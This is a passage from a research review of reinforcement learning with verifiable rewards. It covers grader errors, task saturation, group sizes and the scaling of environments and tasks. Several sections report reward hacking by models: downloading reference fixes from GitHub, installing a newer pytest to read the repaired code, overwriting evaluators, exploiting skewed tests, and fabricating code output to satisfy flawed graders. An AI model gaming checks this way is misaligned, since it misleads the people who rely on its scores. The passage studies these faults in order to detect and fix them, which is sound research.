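The *RLVE* puzzles made the model better at puzzles and slightly worse on the other four tests, as Mechanize's objection would predict. But the same puzzles raised two smaller models' scores on those four tests by about 2 points on average, and Reasoning Gym helped a small Qwen model with competition mathematics. Procedural tasks can therefore teach small models general skills, but the evidence that they do so for stronger models is weak. SPADE did better on both kinds of test, although outside puzzles it beat the untrained model by only 2.9 points. SPADE also chose its best checkpoint using the same eight tests, which probably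 inflates the result.

Outside material helps, but it may not have to be new to the model. SPADE's documents include ordinary web pages of the kind used in pretraining, so the model had probably read many similar ones. The documents may have helped mainly by steering the designer towards subjects it would not otherwise have chosen. There is enough public text to do this for mathematics and science. The files and working habits of a law firm or a hospital are much less likely to be public, and a model that has never seen them is unlikely to invent them accurately.

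## Faulty graders and how they are tested

A task, whether made by people, programs or models, adds to the usable supply only if its grader is accurate enough for training. Graders make two kinds of error: false passes, which reward wrong results, and false failures, which reject correct ones.

Under GRPO, a false pass makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, including the mistake. If that attempt is the only pass in its group, it also gets the largest possible advantage. A false failure makes a good method less likely if other attempts in the group pass. If the rejected attempt was the group's only success, the model learns nothing from that success.

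Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that exact-answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while unit tests and judging models more often accept wrong ones. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Judging models have accepted responses that consisted of a single colon.

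### Why harder tasks need more exact graders

Suppose a model truly succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 succeed and 9,800 fail, and the grader passes 196 of the failures. It therefore rewards 396 attempts, of which 49.5% are wrong. If s is the true success rate, f is the share of failures that pass, and the grader never rejects a right result, the wrong share of rewarded attempts is

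f(1 − s) / (s + f(1 − s))

The table shows how this share grows with difficulty when f stays at 2%, and how small f must be to keep the share at 2%.

| True success rate | Wrong share of rewarded attempts when f is 2% | f needed to hold the wrong share at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 0.23% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.5% | 79.9% | 0.01% |

If a grader works well on tasks the model solves half the time, it would have to pass failed attempts at about one-fiftieth the rate it does there to be equally reliable on tasks the model solves 2% of the time.

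False passes can also make an impossible task look learnable. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to pass a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they train on it. If f is 2%, a model would pass an impossible task at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time.

False failures can also be more common on harder tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model that checked responses without a reference answer rejected 49% of the correct ones for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

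### Defects in real environments

Coding environments can contain the answer if the builder leaves in the repository's later history. *Avalon-M1*, which describes a model that the company General Reasoning trained in 147 environments, reports this fault in SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. Even with the later history removed, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit of OpenSWE downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports that its model, given a task to fix a bug in the testing program pytest, installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired code.

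Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that blocks both routes by excluding later history and network access. Some training environments need the network to download packages, so General Reasoning wrote rules for which sites and files an agent can reach.

If a model can change the tests or the program that runs them, it can award itself a pass. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model ended up overwriting its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

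A grader may also give too much credit for very little work. One of General Reasoning's tasks was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible test cases for one function expected it to report a failure. The three top-scoring drivers reported a failure every time. They scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of that came from this shortcut. The best driver that didn't use it scored 0.37.

Tests can also require details that the instruction leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker pylint whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is missing from the problem description. A model that fixes the bug but names the function differently fails. In another task, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized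 the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one it recalled a parameter that the developers had added in a later release.

### What audits have found

Several teams have measured how common these faults are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company used to recommend as a replacement. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked tasks from BIRD, in which a model turns a question into a database query.

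In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for false passes. A model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution to check for differences in behavior. Rajan then made the same comparison for passing attempts in three public training sets.

| Pool | Sample | Fault | Share with the fault |
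|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently | Serious fault in tests or description | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | 731 tasks | Serious fault in tests or description | 27.4% by agent review, 34.1% by engineers |
| BIRD (Zhu and Kang) | 600 tasks | Needed correction | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Rajan) | 49 tasks | Accepts a patch that behaves differently from the reference | 22.4%, or 57.8% with a stronger attacker |
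| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | 873 passing attempts | Wrong fix | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data (Rajan) | 485 passing attempts | Wrong fix | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data (Rajan) | 384 passing attempts | Wrong fix | 2.3% |

The 59.4% applies to the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified and amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The problems that OpenAI didn't audit may include others. Most of the faults caused false failures. Of the audited problems, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, which is more checking than most training tasks receive.

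Rajan's two rates for SWE-bench Verified show how much the result depends on the attacker. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the lower rate and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the higher one. Both attackers could see part of the reference solution, which a model in training normally can't, and the stronger attacker's rate was only 32% without it. Some of the differing patches may also have been valid alternatives. The rates for the training sets are probably a better guide to what happens when a model is trying to solve the task, but they rely entirely on models to judge which fixes were wrong.

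False passes are easier to overlook than false failures, because a failed attempt gives people a reason to inspect the task. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review.

### How much the errors harm training

Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate many errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO does when a grader errs at random. They found that the direction of learning depends on one number:

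J = (share of right results that pass) − (share of wrong results that pass)

If J is above zero, the model improves, and errors mainly slow the improvement. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments with a small Qwen model on Python problems matched these predictions. In the earlier example J is 0.98, even though half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The grader passes every right result but only one wrong result in 50, so over many groups the right method becomes more likely relative to each of the mistakes.

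In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with random errors in the test results. All three work at Handshake AI, which sells training data. Inverting every result in a random 20% of the groups of attempts lowered the final score by less than a percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, about 60% of the signal is left. Inverting the results of 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

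Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion. A model they trained on mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong scored 8 to 10% lower than a model trained with correct keys. An earlier study had reported much less harm, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. On the database tasks, where the errors were ordinary human mistakes, models trained on the 600 originals were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

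The results differ mainly because the types of error differ. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so correct scores outnumbered inverted ones over the whole run. A wrong answer key produces the same error every time, so more attempts don't average it out.

The damage can be much greater if the model learns to cause false passes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted flaws in an otherwise perfect grader for arithmetic problems. Random errors only delayed training. A flaw that rejected right answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid the format. When the grader passed any response containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and its true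 score fell almost to zero. This collapse can happen even if very few wrong answers pass at the start.

In the worked example too, training can still succeed if the 2% of failures that pass are scattered mistakes. If they all come from one trick that always works, such as downloading the fix, the grader gives the trick the same score as a real solution. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several methods always pass, the one that is most common at the start tends to become dominant. Here the trick and the real solution start out almost equally common, so the model could easily learn the trick.

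Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They cite one experiment in which loose unit tests raised the training score by 8.4 points and changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. A builder therefore can't use the error rate alone to decide whether a task is usable, and has to find out what the errors are. But 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and none tested how grader errors affect training on long agent tasks.

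### How builders check a task

The first checks need no judgement. Xiaomi runs the tests before and after the reference fix and repeats them eight times to catch unstable results. The SWE-rebench V2 pipeline does the same with three repeats. General Reasoning also recommends scoring empty and constant answers, which should earn about zero. This check would have exposed the problem with the graphics driver task.

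A blind solve tests whether a second person, who hasn't seen the solution, can complete the task from the instruction alone. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible unless another annotator has solved it blind. Blind solves can also reveal unstated requirements. In the pylint task, a second engineer would probably have given the function a different name and failed the tests.

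Builders then read transcripts of models attempting the task. Xiaomi automates much of this. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent receives the four transcripts and patches, the tests, and the reference solution. The auditor first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the score. If it considers a passing attempt wrong, the tests may be too weak, and if it considers a failing attempt right, they may be too strict.

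Xiaomi also runs a "hack agent" that looks for ways to pass tasks without doing the work. The team closed the loopholes the agent found and ran it again, and each round exposed more, including many that nobody had seen in training. They stopped when the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. Because the agent could have missed some loopholes, Xiaomi kept auditing attempts during training and gave confirmed cheating a score of zero. Confirmed cheating made up less than 2% of attempts throughout the final run.

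General Reasoning also audited its environments before training, but found many types of fault only after the run had begun. It checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days and made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, the feedback or error messages had revealed part of the reference answer or the hidden tests.

Repairing a grader can introduce new faults. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block known cheats, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result wrongly rejected the reference solution. Adding those 65 would have replaced false passes with false failures. In one run, a judging model classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

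### Why checking limits the supply

These procedures help explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees see maintaining quality at scale, rather than finding experts, as the main constraint. A company can hire more people to write tasks, but someone else has to check everything they write. One researcher said it is hard to find people to oversee the work, to keep contractors motivated, and to make sure they aren't just using language models. A founder said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

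Published audits indicate how much labour it takes to check and repair tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems it audited. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan tried to cheat on 100 tasks from the repaired version, the graders for 23 of them still accepted a cheat.

Checking code is becoming cheaper. Rajan's audit of Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51, and a later version of the repair process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. But this kind of checking relies on running each patch against a reference solution, which isn't possible for work such as legal memos. Human checking will therefore probably limit the supply of office and professional tasks for longer than it limits the supply of coding tasks.

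A builder who can't afford these checks can discard every task that a strong model rarely passes, but this also removes the hardest of the sound tasks. About 41% of the hard problems in OpenAI's sample had no serious fault, and a strong model could still learn from those.

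## Why tasks stop teaching as models improve

Even a task with a perfect grader teaches a model for only part of a training run. GRPO needs a mix of passes and failures in each group of attempts, so once the model passes the task every time, further attempts waste computing power.

### The chance that a group teaches anything

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains both passes and failures is therefore

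1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this chance for several pass rates. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed to get one informative group, which is 8 divided by the chance for a group of 8.

| Pass rate | Informative groups, G = 8 | Informative groups, G = 64 | Attempts per informative group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | about 1,000 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 54 |
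| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 8 |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 104 |

Getting an informative group therefore takes about six times as many attempts at a 2% pass rate as at 70%, and about twelve times as many at 99%. Larger groups are more likely to be informative, but at a 2% pass rate the model still needs 50 attempts on average for each pass, whether in groups of 8 or 64.

Models also learn different things from very hard and very easy tasks. They learn what works from a rare pass on a hard task, but mostly what to avoid from a rare failure on an easy one.

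*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested the extreme case with 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had either always passed or always failed in 512 attempts. When the model trained on them, the advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates. A task that the model passes only some of the time may still give a weak signal. According to *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), the most useful tasks are those of intermediate difficulty on which the model's responses vary most.

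### Rules for choosing tasks

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one pass in 64 or 128 attempts. Requiring one pass is a rough filter. With 64 attempts, it would reject, by chance, about 27% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%. With 128 attempts, it would reject about 8% of them, but it would also admit nearly half of the tasks with a pass rate of 0.5%.

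One interviewee suggested discarding tasks once they reach a pass rate of about 70%. Tasks at that rate still provide signal, since 94% of groups of eight attempts are informative, so a better reason to discard them is that easy tasks interfere with learning harder ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when training mixed coding problems of different difficulties, the easy ones tended to dominate, which limited progress on the rest.

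Interviewees also want a spread of difficulties, for example some tasks with a 0% pass rate, some with 5% and some with 30%. Tasks at 0% are included because some of them become learnable after the model has trained on the others, unless they are defective and nobody could pass them. That only happens if the easier tasks teach skills that the harder ones need, so one researcher said that tasks should draw on common skills.

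### How quickly a pool runs out

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens by training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the 12,000 problems of MATH12K, with eight attempts at each. At the start, the share of problems the model solved on all eight attempts was close to zero. Within 50 steps it was more than half, and it then levelled off at about 75%. The model always failed another 5%. That left about 2,400 problems, a fifth of the dataset, that could still teach it something.

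Tasks also saturate in longer runs on more varied pools. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training a small model that had already trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The model attempted each task 16 times, and only 41% of attempts were on tasks with both successes and failures.

The set of useful tasks changes as a model trains, so a builder can't identify them just once. *Train at Moving Edge* sorted tasks by how much signal they gave at step 500 and again at step 1,000, and many had moved to a different class. Some had become too easy, while others had only just become solvable for the model.

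Performance can also plateau while the pool still has plenty of hard problems. Sancaktar and colleagues trained a model on sets of 25,000 and 81,000 real coding problems, and performance levelled off early with both. They link this to falling entropy, meaning that the model's attempts become more alike. A model that always tries the same approach to a hard problem is unlikely to find one that works.

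### Training repeatedly on a few tasks

A company with too few tasks can reuse them. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training constant but drew it from smaller and smaller sets of mathematics problems. For example, a run of 50,000 problems could use 50,000 different problems once or 2,000 problems 25 times each. Scores on held-out problems didn't fall significantly with up to 25 repeats. With 100 repeats, the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of others.

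This seems to conflict with how quickly MATH12K saturated. One likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues used a pool of problems already filtered for difficulty by its makers, which probably took longer to saturate. Their experiments covered only mathematics, and the limit for long agent tasks could be quite different.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by training a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem. They tried several problems separately, including one about wind pressure on a sail. The best problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

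The model was soon passing its one problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each. By the formula, even at a 99% pass rate, about 10 of the 128 groups would contain a failure and provide a little signal, which may explain the continued improvement. Wang and colleagues also rewarded varied output, which they found important. Overfitting began only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts.

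Most of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for varied output, not for correct answers, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a handful of tasks could teach a model something new.

Later work has looked for more effective training problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than natural ones. *Beyond Variance* (2026) selects a pair of problems by estimating the model's pass rates just before training, instead of using results from an earlier run.

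### Skipping uninformative groups

The simplest remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt got the same score. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The training program keeps drawing tasks and generating attempts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. Adding dynamic sampling to a system with several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME competition from 42% to 50%. Each step required more attempts, but the model needed fewer steps, so training took no longer overall.

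Dynamic sampling prevents empty groups from diluting a batch, but the company still pays to generate them. Late in Xu and colleagues' run, about 80% of the pool was uninformative, so a program drawing tasks at random would have had to generate about five groups for each one it kept. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid this by predicting which tasks will give mixed results before generating any attempts.

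*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for using the same group size for every task. At a 2% pass rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass, so dynamic sampling usually discards the tasks that would challenge the model most. Training then concentrates on medium-difficulty tasks.

### More attempts on hard tasks

*Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder tasks more attempts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shifts attempts towards tasks whose results still vary. In one run on MATH, most problems soon stopped needing extra attempts, and the ones that kept getting them were of intermediate difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute and gives more weight to the rare correct attempts that dynamic sampling finds.

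*BroRL* tested much larger groups on the small model that had stopped improving. With 512 attempts per task instead of 16, the useful share of attempts rose from 41% to 62%. After a further 10 to 11 million attempts under each setting, the results were as follows:

| Test | Before | 16 attempts per task | 512 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Code | 52.0 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
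| Reasoning Gym puzzles | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.7 |

The larger groups also ran almost twice as fast on the same hardware, because the chips spent less time waiting for data from memory. But the benchmark gains were small, and some benchmarks didn't improve under either setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the best group size, meaning the number of attempts per problem, more systematically, using about 120,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the best size increases with a run's computing power, but only up to a point. Groups of 2,048 attempts, the largest they tried, were no better than groups of 512. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems it could already solve, and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones, so that it solved more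 of them.

They argue that such a limit is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as extra computing power in pretraining eventually needs more data to be useful. If so, larger groups can delay a company's need for new tasks but can't remove it.

### Ordering tasks by difficulty

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a curriculum, which presents easy tasks before hard ones, with training on a mixture. They trained two Qwen models in each of five environments, including a shopping site, a search engine and a simulated household. The curriculum did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but the average advantage was only about 0.6 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about a point on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model hardly anything.

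Sancaktar and colleagues had less success with the same order on coding problems. Starting with easy problems made the model learn faster, but the model then did worse on harder test problems than when it started with medium problems. They suspect that easy problems make the model's attempts less varied before it reaches problems that require exploration. Starting with the hardest problems made results vary widely between runs, because early progress depended on a few lucky successes.

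The researchers also tested whether easier versions of a hard problem could help models learn to solve it. A model wrote 1,012 chains of three related problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a network. Models trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than models trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The benefit on outside tests was marginal. Ordering tasks is easy to try, but neither study suggests that it can make up for a shortage of suitable ones.

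### Hints and partial solutions

When a model almost never passes a task unaided, a hint can make the task learnable by giving the model successful attempts to learn from. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight attempts is informative, meaning that it includes both passes and failures, rises from 0.8% to 83%.

The model eventually has to solve the problem without the hint. One approach, which Sancaktar and colleagues describe from earlier work, starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back until the model solves the whole problem. This requires a worked solution, which is available for bug fixes taken from old code changes but not for problems that nobody has solved.

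### Making tasks harder

Hints don't help with tasks that the model always passes, which made up most of the uninformative problems in Xu and colleagues' run. For these, they join two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. In one example, the model must first find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the second problem, it must simplify an expression that contains the number 1. To combine the problems, Xu and colleagues call the sum X, replace the 1 with Y, and state that Y is 6 less than X. The answer to the second problem stays the same, so the existing answer key still works.

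Joining problems in this way reduced the share that one small model always passed, from 81.5% to 41.4%. Xu and colleagues then trained models on a set of combined problems the same size as the original pool. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Original problems | Combined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 33.6 |
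| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 37.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 29.2 | 40.7 |

The gain for the largest model is probably inflated, since it scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model after ordinary training. Training on single problems, then pairs, then groups of three did better still, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 36.4.

A pool of 12,000 problems can still be exhausted, even though it can yield about 144 million ordered pairs. If a model passes each of two problems 99% of the time, independently, it will pass the pair about 98% of the time. The share of informative groups of eight attempts rises only from 8% to 15%. The pairs also test mostly the same skills as the original problems, along with the ability to keep track of a longer argument.

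Sancaktar and colleagues had a "teacher" model write coding problems and adjust their difficulty based on a "student" model's results. The student typically attempts each problem 32 times. If it passes more than 65% of the time, the teacher makes the problem harder, and if it never passes, the teacher makes it easier. One problem was to count the combinations of dice that add up to a given total. The student's pass rate fell from 87.5% to 25% when the teacher also limited the number of dice.

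This process produced about four times as many usable problems as writing each one in a single try. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 generated problems to 25,000 real ones gave better results on most coding measures than using 81,000 real ones. The student was the teacher model with less time to reason, so the results showed that a strong model can write useful problems for weaker ones, but it's less clear that a company could use the method to challenge its best model. Puzzle generators such as RLVE can raise the difficulty without a stronger teacher, but only in the ways their authors programmed.

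### Scores without a ceiling

Some tasks have no top score that a model can reach every time. Barber and Denain mention nanoGPT speedrunning, which means training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. If all eight attempts reach the standard but take different times, a grader that rewards speed can still rank them, and any faster method found later would score higher than the current best.

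But an open-ended score doesn't guarantee a useful signal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it gives small differences as much weight as large ones. Once the model has stopped finding improvements, the eight run times might differ by only a fraction of a second because of random variation in the hardware. The fastest attempt would still get a large positive advantage, and training would reinforce whatever the model happened to do in it. Such tasks also take a lot of compute, since each attempt at a speedrun includes at least one training run.

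### Whether hard problems are running out

In mathematics, people are running out of hard problems with known answers. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was released in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. An article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem by September 2026. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98%, and describes the benchmark as saturated.

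If a training pool had an average pass rate of 98%, at most 15% of groups of eight attempts would be informative, however difficulty varied among the tasks. A model could still learn from the problems if it did worse in training than in a benchmark run, where it may have more time to think, and smaller models could learn from them for much longer. But the score shows how hard it has become for specialists to write problems with short, checkable answers that challenge the best models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had already said that demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking".

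Mathematics still has plenty of unsolved problems, but attempts at them can't be graded against a known answer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a new Epoch AI benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each is stated formally in Lean, so a program can check a proof or disproof even though no one knew beforehand which was possible.

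Such problems could be used for training, but under GRPO a model learns nothing from them until one of its attempts succeeds. Some are clearly within reach, since OpenAI reports that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Others may have a pass rate of zero for years, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Builders could add lemmas and special cases of intermediate difficulty, like Sancaktar and colleagues' stepping stones, but a person or model would first have to find them.

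Long office and engineering tasks are much further from saturation. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. At that average pass rate, up to 92% of groups of eight attempts could be informative, though the share would be lower if the model always passed some tasks and never passed others. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on an index of coding-agent tests, with 70 to Astra's 67. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. These scores are from September 2026, and newer models may do better.

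For this kind of work, the cost of an attempt is a bigger problem than a lack of difficulty. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. Checking whether a model can pass such a task once in 64 attempts would take up to 43 hours of agent time. If the pass rate were 2%, each informative group of eight attempts would take another 36 hours on average. The attempts can run in parallel, but the company still has to pay for all of them, and most would teach the model nothing.

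## What more environments, tasks and attempts each add

A company with more compute for reinforcement learning can use it for more attempts at each task, more tasks in its existing environments, or more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three by what changes. More attempts change neither the task nor the software. More tasks change the goal, the constraints or the starting data, but not how the software works. A new environment changes which actions the model can take, what those actions do, what the model can observe, or what feedback it gets.

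The mail application and customer database in which a model had to update Dana Reyes's address form one environment. Having the model try that update 64 times instead of 8 adds attempts. Asking it to merge two duplicate customer records in the same database adds a task. A second customer database, in which an address change takes effect only after a manager approves it, adds an environment.

Zhang and colleagues count two versions of an environment as one if an agent would get the same responses from both for every sequence of actions, even if their code differs. They classify a generation method by its main product. A program that generates a website but checks only the pages needed for one task has produced a task, because the rest of the site may not work. To count as a new environment, the site has to be usable for repeated attempts under its own rules.

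One position paper argues that adding tasks to one environment makes a model better in that environment but doesn't prepare it for software with different rules. The paper accepts that more tasks may be enough for an agent that always works in the same software. Because it is a position paper, the measurements have to come from other sources.

### Varying one quantity at a time

A study by He and colleagues is the most detailed effort to measure the effects of environments, tasks and attempts separately. They trained Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in four domains: mathematics with a Python tool, software engineering, websites, and a group of apps and simulated households. They repeated some of the tests with a Llama model, an older Qwen model and a fifth domain, web search. Most runs used GRPO and some used PPO.

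Each set of runs varied one quantity and fixed the other two. In mathematics, the number of environments ranged from 8 to 256, tasks from 320 to 10,240, and attempts at each task in each environment from 1 to 32. Every run in the sets that varied environments or tasks had the same total of about 2 million attempts, with eight at each of 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment. Each environment therefore appeared in 32,000 pairings when there were 8 environments and in 1,000 when there were 256.

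The mathematics environments are all variants of one Python tool. Only some keep variables from one call to the next. One variant blocks a standard numerical library, and another cuts off output after 200 characters. The model has to detect these differences and work around them, even when the mathematics problem is the same.

He and colleagues measured performance on held-out tasks with a loss, L = −ln(success rate), which is 1.39 at 25% success and 0.69 at 50%. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, they fitted the formula

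L = L∞ + A·E^(−0.41) + B·T^(−0.26) + C·N^(−0.11)

where E, T and N are the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts per task, A, B and C are constants, and L∞ is the loss that remains however much data the model gets. A further term corrects for the way environments and tasks affect each other. A larger exponent means that the loss due to a shortage of that quantity shrinks faster as the quantity grows.

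| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in its own term from doubling it | Increase needed to halve its own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

Increasing one quantity reduces only its own term in the loss. Doubling the number of environments cuts the environment term by 25% but leaves the terms for tasks and attempts unchanged, so the total loss falls by less than 25%.

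Environments, tasks and attempts ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain. The order also held for PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so it isn't specific to GRPO. If anything, the main comparison favours attempts, because going from 1 to 32 attempts used 32 times as many tokens, while the sweeps over environments and tasks used about the same number throughout. With compute equalized, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07.

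He et al. trained the 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of environment and task counts. Adding tasks barely raised success when there were few environments, but it helped when there were more. Their explanation is that new tasks in familiar software bring new goals but use the same actions and responses, which the model has already learned. If they are right, a company's gains from writing more tasks for a handful of applications will run out early.

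### The exponents and the success rates

Before the main experiments, He and colleagues ran a smaller sweep to choose their settings, with the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same domain. It gives a less dramatic picture:

| Quantity | Increase | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 64 to 256 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
| Tasks | about 2,600 to 10,200 | 27.9% | 30.9% |
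| Attempts per task | 2 to 8 | 25.4% | 30.6% |

Each quantity quadrupled, and attempts helped most. One more doubling of any of the three added only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the exponents. He and colleagues also calculated slopes from the loss at neighbouring points, without fitting a curve, and got 0.37 to 0.38 between 64 and 256 environments. A slope that steep would have raised success from 28.1% to about 47%, but success rose only to 31.2%. The exponents changed little when He and colleagues halved or doubled the other two quantities, so the settings of those quantities probably don't explain the difference.

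The exact exponents therefore deserve little weight. The ranking may still hold for a company that makes eight or more attempts per task, but a company that makes only two would probably gain most from adding attempts.

Other research also finds that extra attempts are useful up to a point. When Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4 to 32 attempts with 7-billion-parameter models, groups of 32 gave the lowest loss for a given number of different problems. This matters most to a company that is short of problems. For one that is short of compute, the attempts have to come from somewhere. Cheng and colleagues write the total number of attempts in a run as

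total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

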